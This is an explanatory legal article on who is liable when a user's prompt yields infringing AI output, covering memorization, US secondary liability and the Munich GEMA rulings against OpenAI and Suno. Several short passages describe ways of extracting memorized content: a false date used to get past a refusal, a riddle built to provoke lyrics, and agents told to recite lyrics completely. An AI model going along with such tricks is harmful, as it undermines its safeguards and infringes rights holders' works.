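# Who Is Responsible When a User's Prompt Produces a Harmful or Infringing AI Output: How Courts Decide

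## What the defense says and the legal questions it raises

The user-prompt defense is the argument that the person who typed a prompt into an AI system, not the company that provides the system, is legally responsible for the output. AI companies have used it most openly in copyright cases, and they make related arguments when people sue them over false statements or dangerous advice.

A user might ask a chatbot, "What are the lyrics of [song]?" and receive copyrighted lyrics. The user chose the song and asked for its text, but the company chose the training data, built the model and runs the computers that produced the answer. Before a court can decide who owes the songwriter anything, it has to decide whose act the answer was, a step known as attribution. In a Munich case about song lyrics, OpenAI argued that the user who issued the command, not the chatbot, generated the output, according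 to the law firm Heuking (2025).

### How a prompt becomes an output

A language model consists largely of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on memorization by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann (2025), describes how a trained model generates text. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through the model. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, and the software adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability.

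The model is a function *f*<sub>θ</sub> that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability distribution, and the sampling procedure *g*<sub>φ</sub> picks a token from that distribution. An answer of *k* tokens to a prompt *z* is (*g*<sub>φ</sub> ∘ *f*<sub>θ</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>(*z*). Training fixes the parameters θ. The settings φ control how much chance enters the choice, which is why the same prompt can produce different answers. In an ordinary chatbot, the provider usually sets φ as well, so the user contributes only *z*. Image generators use other methods, but the user's role is similar. A user writes "cat in a red and white striped hat", and the model returns one of the many pictures that would fit.

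The provider's part begins long before the user types a prompt. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of an output into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the later adjustment of the model, and prompting belongs to only one. The provider selects the training data and decides whether to remove duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorize text that appears repeatedly in its training data. It also chooses the model's architecture and size. It can train the finished model further to refuse certain requests, and it can add software that blocks some prompts or, with an output filter, some answers. Different companies may make these choices. For example, a developer can build an application on Llama, a model that Meta released for others to download, without changing its parameters. The developer then provides the answers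 to users but had no say over the training data.

Users sometimes paste in passages, upload pictures, or tell the system a false story to get around a refusal. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider with detailed logs could often prove whether protected material in an output came from the user.

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a text from its training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text from the model. Regurgitation occurs when such a copy appears in an output, whatever the user intended. If the user was trying to obtain the copy, the regurgitation is also called extraction. Memorization therefore happens during training, and a prompt can only bring out what training has already put into the model. In a well-known extraction experiment, researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion only the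 name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a slightly grainy version of a photograph from its training set.

An output can raise copyright problems without memorization in this sense. A picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford copies no existing image, but the character is recognizable, and US courts protect some characters across all the works they appear in.

### Four forms of the defense

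In copyright cases, the provider's defense is that the user made the copy. If the defense succeeds, the provider avoids direct liability for the output. In the United States, that liability can bring statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The usual comparison is with the VCR. Microsoft, which *The New York Times* sued together with OpenAI, argued in court that copyright should hinder language models no more than it had hindered the VCR. Cooper and Grimmelmann think the comparison fails because a VCR can copy any film in the same way, while a model can reproduce only the works it has memorized, so the provider's choices have already favored some outputs before the user enters a prompt.

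The US Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to commissioning an artist with general instructions, so it doubts that prompting alone makes someone an author. *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (National Law Review, 2026) extends this reasoning to infringement, suggesting that users who have too little control over an output to own it may also have too little to infringe copyright through it. This argument is weaker when the user designed the prompt to reproduce a specific work.

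User misuse is a defense from product liability and negligence law. A provider can admit that its system produced the harmful answer and still win if the injured person used the system in an improper way that the provider could not foresee. AI companies have also blamed user misuse in copyright disputes. In January 2024 OpenAI described the *Times*'s examples of copied articles as "misuse" and as "not typical or allowed user activity", and Anthropic, sued over song lyrics, pointed to terms of service that forbid users to seek infringing content. Such terms can shift costs to users, as OpenAI's do by requiring business users to reimburse it for certain third-party claims, but they do not bind a songwriter who never agreed to them.

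Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that engineers plan for hostile use. A credit-card processor that loses customer data cannot excuse itself by saying that the hacker was an adversary. They also note that OpenAI said in the same statement that it was making its systems more resistant to such attacks, which shows that it expected them. How often ordinary users ask for lyrics or articles is a factual question, and the companies hold most of the data that would settle it.

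Defamation law concerns false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation, so it gives the provider a different defense. The provider argues that the user knew the answer might be false, so nobody asserted anything as fact. If a court agrees, the claim fails, even though the provider's model wrote every word. A Georgia court accepted a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025, relying on ChatGPT's warnings, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The argument does not help the provider in the lyrics case, because a copy infringes whether or not anyone believes it.

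Finally, a provider may borrow an argument from online platform law and say that it only carries other people's content. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects services from claims that treat them as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. US copyright law has separate "safe harbors" for services that store users' files, if they remove infringing material after notice and have a policy for terminating repeat infringers. European law has a hosting exemption, which lasts until the service learns that the content is unlawful. A service covered by one of these rules can avoid liability without proving that it acted carefully. But a chatbot's answer is usually text that no other person wrote or uploaded in that form. Quinn Emanuel finds that courts in the early chatbot cases have mostly looked at the system's design and its foreseeable risks, and have often not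 needed to discuss Section 230.

The four arguments are in tension. A provider that calls itself a neutral tool wants to appear passive, but to show that it took care, it will point to refusals and filters. Every working filter is also some evidence that the provider can control the system's output.

### Who is liable, and on what standard

Direct liability falls on the person who commits the infringing act. US copyright law requires that person to have engaged in volitional conduct, meaning roughly that he or she was the one who made the copy. Secondary liability makes someone answer for another person's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two kinds. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise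 the infringer. Contributory liability applies to a defendant who intentionally brings about the infringement.

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were downloading music illegally. Cox had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Court held that the defendant must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough.

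The *Cox* decision makes the user-prompt defense more valuable. Lee and colleagues, writing before it, expected that an image service would become liable for its users' infringements once Disney had notified it of an infringing picture of Elsa, the heroine of *Frozen*. After *Cox*, notice alone does not make a service contributorily liable. If a court attributes the output to the user, the copyright owner must show inducement, a service tailored to infringement, or vicarious liability. Vicarious liability is also uncertain. AI companies plainly have some control over outputs, but an appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many chatbot subscriptions work the same way. An owner could reply that the ability to produce famous characters draws customers to a service.

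The defense concerns only the copy in the output. If a court finds that the model itself contains an infringing copy of a work, whoever trained the model made that copy before any user entered a prompt.

The standard of fault matters as much as the question of who acted. Direct copyright infringement carries strict liability, so the owner need not show that the infringer knew of the infringement or intended it. A US court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" even though it accepted that he had copied the tune subconsciously. Lee and colleagues see a close parallel between subconscious copying and a model that draws on its training data in ways nobody can fully inspect. Taking care does little to protect a provider once a court treats it as the one who copied, which explains why providers put so much effort into contesting that point.

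In negligence cases, by contrast, courts can weigh the conduct of both sides instead of choosing one author for the act. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) lists what a claimant must prove: that the defendant owed a duty to act with reasonable care, that it acted unreasonably, that this caused the harm, and that the claimant suffered an injury. The user's behavior can be a reason to think the provider's precautions were adequate, and it can also be a rival cause of the harm. Defamation claims in the United States also generally require fault. Product liability can be strict, but disputes over a product's design often depend on which precautions were reasonable.

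### What a ruling decides at each stage

The cases on this subject have reached different stages. When a US court refuses to dismiss a claim, it assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and finds only that they could support liability. The Florida court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's interactions with a minor, made this kind of ruling in 2025, before either side had proved anything. *Walters* ended at summary judgment, where a court decides a claim without a trial because the facts that matter are not in real dispute.

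An interim injunction orders a party to do or stop doing something while the dispute continues. Judges grant it quickly and on limited evidence, and they can reach a different result later. A final judgment decides the claim after the court has heard the evidence, but the loser may still appeal. In *Cox*, a jury awarded $1 billion, but the appeals court rejected one of the two grounds for liability and the Supreme Court then rejected the other. The Munich judgment against OpenAI was a first-instance ruling, still subject to appeal when the European Audiovisual Observatory summarized it. A court's refusal to dismiss a claim shows that an argument against the provider is legally possible, while a judgment that survives appeal gives the argument much stronger support.

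### A scale of prompts

The strength of the user-prompt defense depends heavily on the prompt. Prompts can usefully be ranked by how much the user contributes to the protected or harmful content.

1. An open prompt. A user types "heroic princesses" and the model draws Elsa and Anna from *Frozen*. Lee and colleagues, who devised the example, compare the provider to a bookstore that stocks pirated editions among the legitimate ones: the customer asked for a book, and the store supplied an illegal copy.
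2. A prompt that names the work or character, such as "elsa and anna from frozen". The provider now looks more like a copy shop whose customers operate the machines.
3. A prompt that supplies part of the protected text. The *Times* gave ChatGPT the openings of its own articles, from a sentence to several paragraphs long, and the model continued them.
4. Repeated, deliberate steering. After ChatGPT had refused to draw the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes, one user gave it a false date, so that the strip would appear to be out of copyright, and obtained the picture.

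From step to step, the user's share of the content and the user's intent usually rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. For example, someone who pastes in half an article to have it summarized may receive the other half without asking for it. Even the fourth step does not clearly favor the provider, because the first refusal showed that the system could identify the request as one to decline. Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which both sides might be direct infringers: a user requests a "frozen 3 screenplay" from a service that its provider has specially trained to write sequels to famous films. They regard the choice between user and provider as partly a matter of fact and partly one of policy, because much depends on which analogy a court finds persuasive.

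The request for song lyrics belongs on the second step. It names the song but supplies none of its words, so it still counts as a simple prompt. Under the copy-shop analogy, the user would be the one who made the copy. The Munich court disagreed. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, OpenAI kept control over the act because the prompts were simple, though a user who provokes an output might take that control away. In July 2026 the same court also ruled against the music generator Suno (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*).

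## The Munich song cases: GEMA v. OpenAI and GEMA v. Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, has won two cases in Munich in which the defendant blamed the prompts for the output. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. On July 31, 2026, it ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, in a case about compositions. GEMA's side had typed all the prompts, so both companies could argue that GEMA had made the copies it was suing over.

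### The questions GEMA put to ChatGPT

The OpenAI case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs: "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer, "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer, "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey, "Junge" by Jan Vetter, and "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that its training data contained all nine. The court's full judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), deals with two of the models behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

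GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", "Who wrote the lyrics?" and "What is the chorus of [song title]?", and then requested the first and second verses. In further tests they asked for a song's guitar chords and, if the answer contained only chords, for the words as well. They tested both the ordinary chatbot running GPT-4 and custom agents running GPT-4o. A paying user creates a custom agent by giving the chatbot standing instructions. Here the instructions gave each agent the role of an "expert on song lyrics" and stated that it knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The lawyers had switched off web search in the agents, and ChatGPT did not search the web in any of these tests, so the words had to come from the model.

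ChatGPT returned large parts of five songs and mixed real passages with invented lines for the other four. It correctly reproduced only the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" and four lines of "Männer" totaling 15 words. The court examined rhyme, rhythm and imagery and found even these short passages original enough for copyright. The invented lines around them did not make them unrecognizable.

OpenAI said that GEMA had provoked the answers, because the lawyers had tried each prompt several times and the "expert" role had steered the model away from its neutral behavior. To show what provocation could achieve, OpenAI submitted its own riddle with 13 questions. The user asks for, among other things, another word for "without breath", the result of six times six, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and finally for the everyday name of a device with blades that moves air.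 The model then has to join the answers into one sentence. The result combined phrases from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court agreed that a user can provoke an output in this way, but it found GEMA's few plain questions very different from such elaborate steering.

The court called GEMA's prompts "very simple". In its reasons, it listed the questions but did not discuss the agents' instructions, although OpenAI had objected to them. The description fits well if "simple" means that the prompts did not supply the protected words. Telling a model that it knows every lyric does not give it any lyrics, and a model that had not memorized "Über den Wolken" would have had to invent the verse, as ChatGPT did with other verses.

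If "simple" means typical of ordinary use, the description fits the agents less well. People who want song lyrics rarely set up an expert agent and disable web search first. The instructions may also have made GPT-4o more likely to recite at length, and the court did not compare the agents with an unconfigured chatbot running the same model. OpenAI therefore has a better argument about GPT-4o than about GPT-4, which GEMA tested in the ordinary chatbot. But the argument is limited because OpenAI itself sells the feature for creating such agents.

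### Why the court attributed the outputs to OpenAI

The court examined the outputs under both the author's right to reproduce a work and the separate right to make it available to the public, so that people can access it when and where they choose.

Under European law, a work is made available once the public has the opportunity to access it, even if no one does. The court held that OpenAI had created that opportunity by running a chatbot on models that had memorized the lyrics. On this reasoning, the infringement occurs before any user enters a prompt, which greatly weakens the defense that the user is responsible for the output.

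For the outputs that GEMA had received, LG München I refused to assign the infringement to the user. It traced the infringements to "systemic causes". OpenAI had used the lyrics as training data, prepared the data and trained the models, which memorized the lyrics. It was also responsible for the models' architecture. The prompts were open and did not specify any of the content.

OpenAI asked for the more lenient treatment that courts give to search engines and platforms. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, someone who merely helps others communicate a work is liable only if further conditions are met, above all that they played a central role and acted deliberately. The Munich court answered that these conditions exist to extend liability to indirect participants, so a company that commits the act directly cannot use them to escape liability. The court considered OpenAI responsible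 for what its models contained, and therefore did not regard it as comparable to a hosting platform or hardware supplier.

The court added that OpenAI would have met the further conditions anyway. Users could retrieve the lyrics with simple prompts only because the models had memorized them, and OpenAI ran the service for profit. It had also known about memorization since at least 2021, when researchers, including one from OpenAI, published a study in which they extracted more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2. OpenAI helped confirm the matches.

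The right of reproduction required a different test. The copies were made in the working memory of users' devices and, where ChatGPT saved the conversation, on cloud servers that OpenAI provided. To decide who is liable for such a copy, German courts use criminal law's distinction between perpetrators and people who only assist them. A perpetrator controls how the act unfolds (*Tatherrschaft*). The court found that OpenAI had this control because it operated the models, which generated the specific content of the answers, and was responsible for their architecture and for the memorization. A user does not become the maker of the copy merely by entering the prompt that starts the process.

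The court left open whether a user who provokes an output takes over this control. It did not define provocation, and its only example is the riddle, an easy case because the user had hidden the lyrics in the questions. A harder case would be a user who needs an elaborate trick to get past ChatGPT's refusals and then receives a memorized song. That user steers the system heavily, yet every protected word comes from the model. OpenAI would remain responsible if the source of the content matters most, but the user might be responsible if the complexity of the prompt matters more. The court relied on both considerations and did not have to choose between them, because both supported holding OpenAI responsible in GEMA's tests.

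The court also distinguished ChatGPT from internet radio recorders, online services that record broadcasts at a customer's request. Germany's Federal Court of Justice regards the customer as the maker of such a recording because the service only supplies the equipment. The Munich court said that OpenAI's models are not recording devices, since ChatGPT could reproduce "Bochum" only because OpenAI had trained its models on the song. This reasoning is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection to the VCR comparison.

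### The private copying exception

In the radio recorder cases, it matters who made the copy because German copyright law allows individuals to make copies for private, non-commercial use. OpenAI also invoked this exception, but the defense failed because the court had already identified OpenAI as the maker of the copies, and only a natural person can rely on the exception. The court also considered copying on OpenAI's scale incompatible with the reasons for allowing private copying.

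If the court had treated the user as the maker of the copy, it might have found no infringement of the reproduction right. A user who asked ChatGPT for "Über den Wolken" in order to sing it at home could then claim the exception. OpenAI would at most have assisted that user, and under German law assistance creates liability only if the person assisted acted unlawfully. The songwriter would therefore have no claim against either of them over this copy. In the United States, however, treating the user as the maker does not by itself make the copy lawful.

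The exception has limits that would help GEMA even then. A company whose employees use ChatGPT at work cannot claim it. It also does not cover copies from an obviously unlawful source, so a court that regards the model as an infringing copy would have to ask whether users could have known. The court also based the ban on outputs on the right to make a work available to the public, which the exception does not cover.

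### The copy inside the model

The court separately found that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. German case law defines a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The court considered the elements of this definition in order.

The court first considered whether the models had memorized the lyrics. OpenAI had trained them on the lyrics, and simple prompts reproduced recognizable passages. The texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court then held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the parameters. OpenAI objected that nobody could point to a set of data in the model that corresponded to a particular song. The court considered identifying such a set unnecessary and compared the model to a JPEG file, in which the information about a picture is scattered. An MP3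 file also counts as a copy, although compression discards part of the recording. Finally, a user could make the lyrics perceptible with a screen and a few simple prompts.

The parties disagreed about whether the model already contained the lyrics before it received a prompt. OpenAI said that the probabilities of particular words form only when the model processes a prompt. GEMA said that the parameters are fixed after training, that the same input always produces the same probabilities, and that these are often close to 100 percent for memorized text. In the notation introduced earlier, GEMA located the lyrics in the parameters θ and attributed the garbled lines to the sampling settings φ, both of which were OpenAI's responsibility. GEMA's prompt *z* contained little more than a title. LG München I did not decide in detail how memorization works, because it was enough for the court that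 the model could reproduce the lyrics.

In this part of the judgment, prompts serve only as evidence of what the model contains. The court noted that researchers can also detect memorization by measuring how confidently a model predicts each word, even when they do not know the training data. So even if a provoked output is weak evidence, other evidence can prove the memorization. OpenAI could not blame a user for this copy and did not contest that it was the right defendant for this claim.

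It relied instead on the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for the automated analysis of works. The court accepted that the exception applies in principle to training AI models and permits the copies a company makes while assembling its training data. The legislature could allow these copies without payment because analyzing a work for patterns does not compete with the author's exploitation of it. In the court's view, retaining the whole text in a model goes beyond analysis, and if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

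The court therefore issued two prohibitions, one against storing the lyrics in the models and one against reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. An output filter might satisfy the second prohibition, but the lyrics would still be in the model. The court refused OpenAI's request for at least six months to adapt, because GEMA had sent its formal warning a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months. The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

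### Suno and the prompts that contained the lyrics

Suno's customers can enter a text, choose a musical style and give the song a title, and the software returns two recordings. GEMA sued over six pieces that Suno's versions 3.5 and 4 had imitated. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's title, a style and the original lyrics, and repeated the same prompt many times (LG München I, 2026).

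| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German popular song) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | disco, late 70s | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Latino pop | 4 |

Suno had a much stronger user-prompt defense than OpenAI. It counted 338 targeted attempts over several months and argued that GEMA's deliberate intervention had broken the link between Suno and the output, so GEMA alone, as the user, was responsible for the results. Suno also said that lyrics dictate much of a song because their syllable count, stresses and punctuation determine the rhythm and shape the melody. It called pasting in original lyrics an improper and unusual use of its product, pointed to terms of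 service that forbid the use of protected material, and said that it had introduced filters against protected lyrics.

GEMA disputed each of these points. It said that the lyrics affect only the stress of the syllables and leave the rest of the melody open. It argued that posts in forums and on social media show that users regularly paste in original lyrics. It also said that the filters did not exist when it filed the lawsuit, and that they would only stop regurgitation and leave the memorized songs in the model.

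The defense failed, and the court held the provider liable rather than the user, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The court described GEMA's prompts as simple and open-ended. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, a marketing trade press account, reports that the court ruled this way because the prompts did not determine in advance what the model would produce.

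This reasoning depends on how GEMA framed its claim. It sued only over the compositions, not the lyrics it had typed in. It had specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, so those had to come from Suno's model. A composer can set the same words to music in many ways. Schubert and Loewe both set Goethe's poem "Erlkönig", for example, and their songs are clearly different. If GEMA had sued over the lyrics, Suno could have answered that the user had supplied every word.

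Suno's argument still has some force, because lyrics identify a song very precisely. During training, Suno paired its recordings with descriptive data collected from the web, and its software uses data such as titles, genres and lyrics to call up the patterns it has learned. A user who enters the full lyrics of "Forever Young" with the right title and style is therefore asking for that song about as clearly as the system permits. But this is more like naming the song than supplying it, and the lyrics can call up the tune only because Suno's training connected the two.

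The prompts in the second case were as long as a whole song, yet Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* calls them "relatively simple", so "simple" can hardly mean "short". The court seems to ask whether the user determined the infringing part of the output, which a user can leave to the model even in a prompt of several hundred words.

GEMA said that its other attempts had infringed too and that it had chosen the clearest result for each song, so the 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" do not mean that 175 failed. Suno replied that nobody could reliably obtain a particular song. According to PPC Land, the court partly agreed with Suno and rejected the claim that it had made the songs available to the public, because a listener who may need up to 176 attempts does not have access at a time of their choosing. But the court found that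 Suno had infringed the broader right of communication to the public, which does not have that requirement. The repeated prompting therefore affected which right Suno had infringed, but it did not make GEMA responsible for the outputs. The numbers behind repeated prompting are also in dispute in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*.

### The hosting exemption and the AI Act

Suno also argued that it was a platform for user-generated material, invoking the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act. GEMA answered that its lawsuit was about the tool that generates songs, not about users who publish them afterwards. The court refused the exemption because it regarded the outputs as Suno's own content. PPC Land reports that the simplicity of the prompts was decisive here too, because users had not predetermined the music and Suno was therefore not passively passing on something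 they had provided. The case did not concern Suno's service for sharing finished songs, where a host's defense might be more plausible.

Suno also argued, more ambitiously, that a provider that complies with Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has met all its obligations under copyright law. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. Suno said these duties would make no sense if providers also needed licenses for training and outputs.

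LG München I rejected this reading. The summary is meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and Suno's reading would leave them no rights to enforce. The Act's recitals say that it does not affect the enforcement of copyright. The EU's code of practice for such models also states that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law. In any case, the duties took effect only in August 2025, after the infringements.

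Most of Suno's liability did not depend on prompts. Suno had copied the recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier against downloading, and it had trained its model on them in the United States. The court applied American law to the training and rejected fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. It also held that the model contained copies of the songs. Because Suno kept the model on servers in Germany to give German customers quick responses, the court found that it had infringed German copyright as well.

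### Criticism of the rulings

Legal scholars disagreed about whether a model can be a copy before the court ruled on the question. The judgment cites an article by Leistner and Antoine in support of OpenAI's position that a copy must be a distinct, identifiable object. The court replied that the European decisions behind this requirement concern what can count as a protected work. The best known of them denied copyright to the taste of a cheese spread because tastes are subjective, whereas nobody doubts that a song can be identified. Förster (2026), a law professor, reports partial agreement among scholars and cites Hofmann, who finds the core of the court's view on copies in the model convincing. An English court reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

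Suno also argued that its model's parameters are too small to hold even one percent of the training data, so there was no reason to think they contained these six songs. That limit means the model can't have stored all of its training data, but GEMA didn't need to show that it had. A model can memorize a few works and learn only general patterns from the rest. Famous songs are more likely to be memorized because they circulate in many copies, and repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely.

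A more serious weakness is how GEMA collected its evidence. A claimant who can try many times and select the best result can make a rare event look normal. This barely weakens the proof of memorization for lyrics, because a model that had not learned the 14 lines of "Über den Wolken" would not produce them by chance even in a few thousand attempts. The proof is less certain for melodies. Pop songs in the same style share many melodic phrases, the lyrics determine some of the rhythm, and 176 prompts with two recordings each gave GEMA 352 chances to find a resemblance to "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The judges listened to the recordings and compared the music themselves. According to PPC Land, they turned down Suno's requests for expert evidence. An appeals court may want an expert's opinion on how likely such a resemblance would be without memorization.

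The court did not make attribution depend on how often the act occurs. Under a test of control over the act it did not need to, because frequency affects the amount of harm more than it affects who committed the act. Suno's defenders can also argue that the law should not punish a company for what only a determined litigant does with its product. GEMA's reply that ordinary users paste in lyrics, if correct, answers that argument.

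Another criticism is that the court settled these questions itself. EU law governs the reproduction right and the exception for text and data mining, and a German regional court may ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret them. GEMA asked for a referral in the first case and Suno in the second. The Munich judges declined both times because they considered the existing European decisions clear enough, although a Hungarian court had already referred questions about chatbots and copyright in *Like Company v. Google*. Control over the act is also a German concept, which may fit badly with a right that is meant to be the same across the EU. In the OpenAI case, the court anticipated this objection and said that European case law would lead to the same result, because OpenAI gave many users access to the lyrics for commercial purposes.

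OpenAI said it might have to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany over a marginal aspect of the service, and Suno claimed a constitutional right to develop and operate its models. LG München I told OpenAI that it could buy a license or train a new model. In the second judgment, the court observed that neither German nor EU law recognizes a business model in which a company profits from other people's property free of charge. It left legislators to consider a new exception that would permit such training in return for payment. This answers the companies' arguments under current law, but it does not show that a company could practicably license much of the public web for training, which would be harder than licensing nine song texts.

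### The appeals

OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court (case no. 6 U 3662/25 e) was still undecided on August 19, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). OpenAI had told the regional court to expect a wait of about 18 months for the appeal hearing, which would put it in spring 2027. Reed Smith noted that the Suno judgment was not yet final in August 2026 either. In the meantime, GEMA can provisionally enforce the prohibitions if it deposits security of €200,000 for each prohibition against OpenAI and €150,000 for each one against Suno.

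The higher court can uphold one of the two main findings and reject the other. It could hold that users make the copies in ChatGPT's answers and still prohibit OpenAI from keeping the lyrics in its models. If it instead decides that a model contains no copy, OpenAI's liability would depend on the outputs alone, and the court would have to examine much more closely how GEMA's lawyers had set up their agents.

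## Like Company v. Google: the question before the EU's Court of Justice

The Munich judges declined to refer the GEMA cases to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Court already had a very similar question before it. On April 3, 2025, a regional court near Budapest had sent it four questions about a news publisher's lawsuit against Google, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court. One of them is whether the chatbot's provider makes the copy when a user's instruction matches or refers to a protected text and the chatbot displays that text in its answer. An adviser to the Court gave an opinion on November 3, 2026, and the judges were still deliberating in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

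### The article and the answer

Like Company runs free Hungarian news sites, and its advertising income depends on visitor numbers. On July 21, 2023, one of its sites, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped to put dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, to summarize in Hungarian what the site had published about the plan. The prompt named the site and the subject but contained none of the article's text, so it resembles GEMA's requests for song lyrics.

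Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, holding 1,000 cubic meters of water. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that none of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters.

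Like Company presents this answer as one example of infringements that it says continued from June 2023 to May 2024. It relies on Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive rather than claiming copyright in its articles. Article 15 gives press publishers a separate right to control whether online services copy their publications or make them available. The right does not cover individual words or very short extracts.

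### The four questions

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out what the Hungarian court wants to know. In simplified form, the questions are:

1. Does a chatbot's answer communicate a press publication to the public if it displays partly identical text that is long enough to be protected? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
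2. Does training a language model involve reproducing the publications used for it?
3. If so, does the exception for text and data mining permit that reproduction?
4. If a user's instruction matches the text of a press publication or refers to it, and the answer displays all or part of the publication, has the chatbot's provider reproduced it?

The fourth question covers two kinds of prompt. An instruction that "matches" the text presumably contains it, as when someone pastes in an article and asks for a shorter version. An instruction that "refers to" the text only identifies the article, so the system has to find the words or reproduce them from its training. Google's argument fits the first kind, since it told the Hungarian court that Gemini can return a reworked article to someone who included the original text in the prompt. But nobody had given Gemini the dolphin article, so this argument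 does little to explain the answer in dispute.

Google also called Gemini a creative tool without a fixed database of texts. It said the answer used only some of the article's facts and was mostly "hallucination", meaning text the model had invented. It argued that the answer reached no new public, because every internet user could already read the article. It also argued that any copying was too brief to matter or fell under the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining.

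Like Company replied that the answer showed Gemini had access to the article. The publisher had agreed to appear in search results, but in its view this did not allow a chatbot to retell its articles without payment. It also said it was irrelevant that the text appeared in a chat window instead of on a results page.

### What the Advocate General proposed

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court before the judges deliberate. The opinion does not bind the judges, but they usually follow it, according to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). The Court held its hearing on March 10, 2026. The opinion was first scheduled for September 3 but came two months late. AFP expects the judgment within about six months of the opinion, which would mean by May 2027.

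In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to answer only the first and fourth questions. He considers the two questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of a press publication. He discussed training anyway, but reserved the right to refine some of his views in later cases. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. But developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

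In assessing Gemini's answers, Advocate General Szpunar began from the principle that the publisher's right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts. According to the Court of Justice's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether a chatbot infringes the reproduction right then depends on two factors: whether it obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and whether its answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original. Rijo treats these as separate ways to infringe. That reading fits the opinion, in which Szpunar examines the technical copies made during retrieval separately from the answer.

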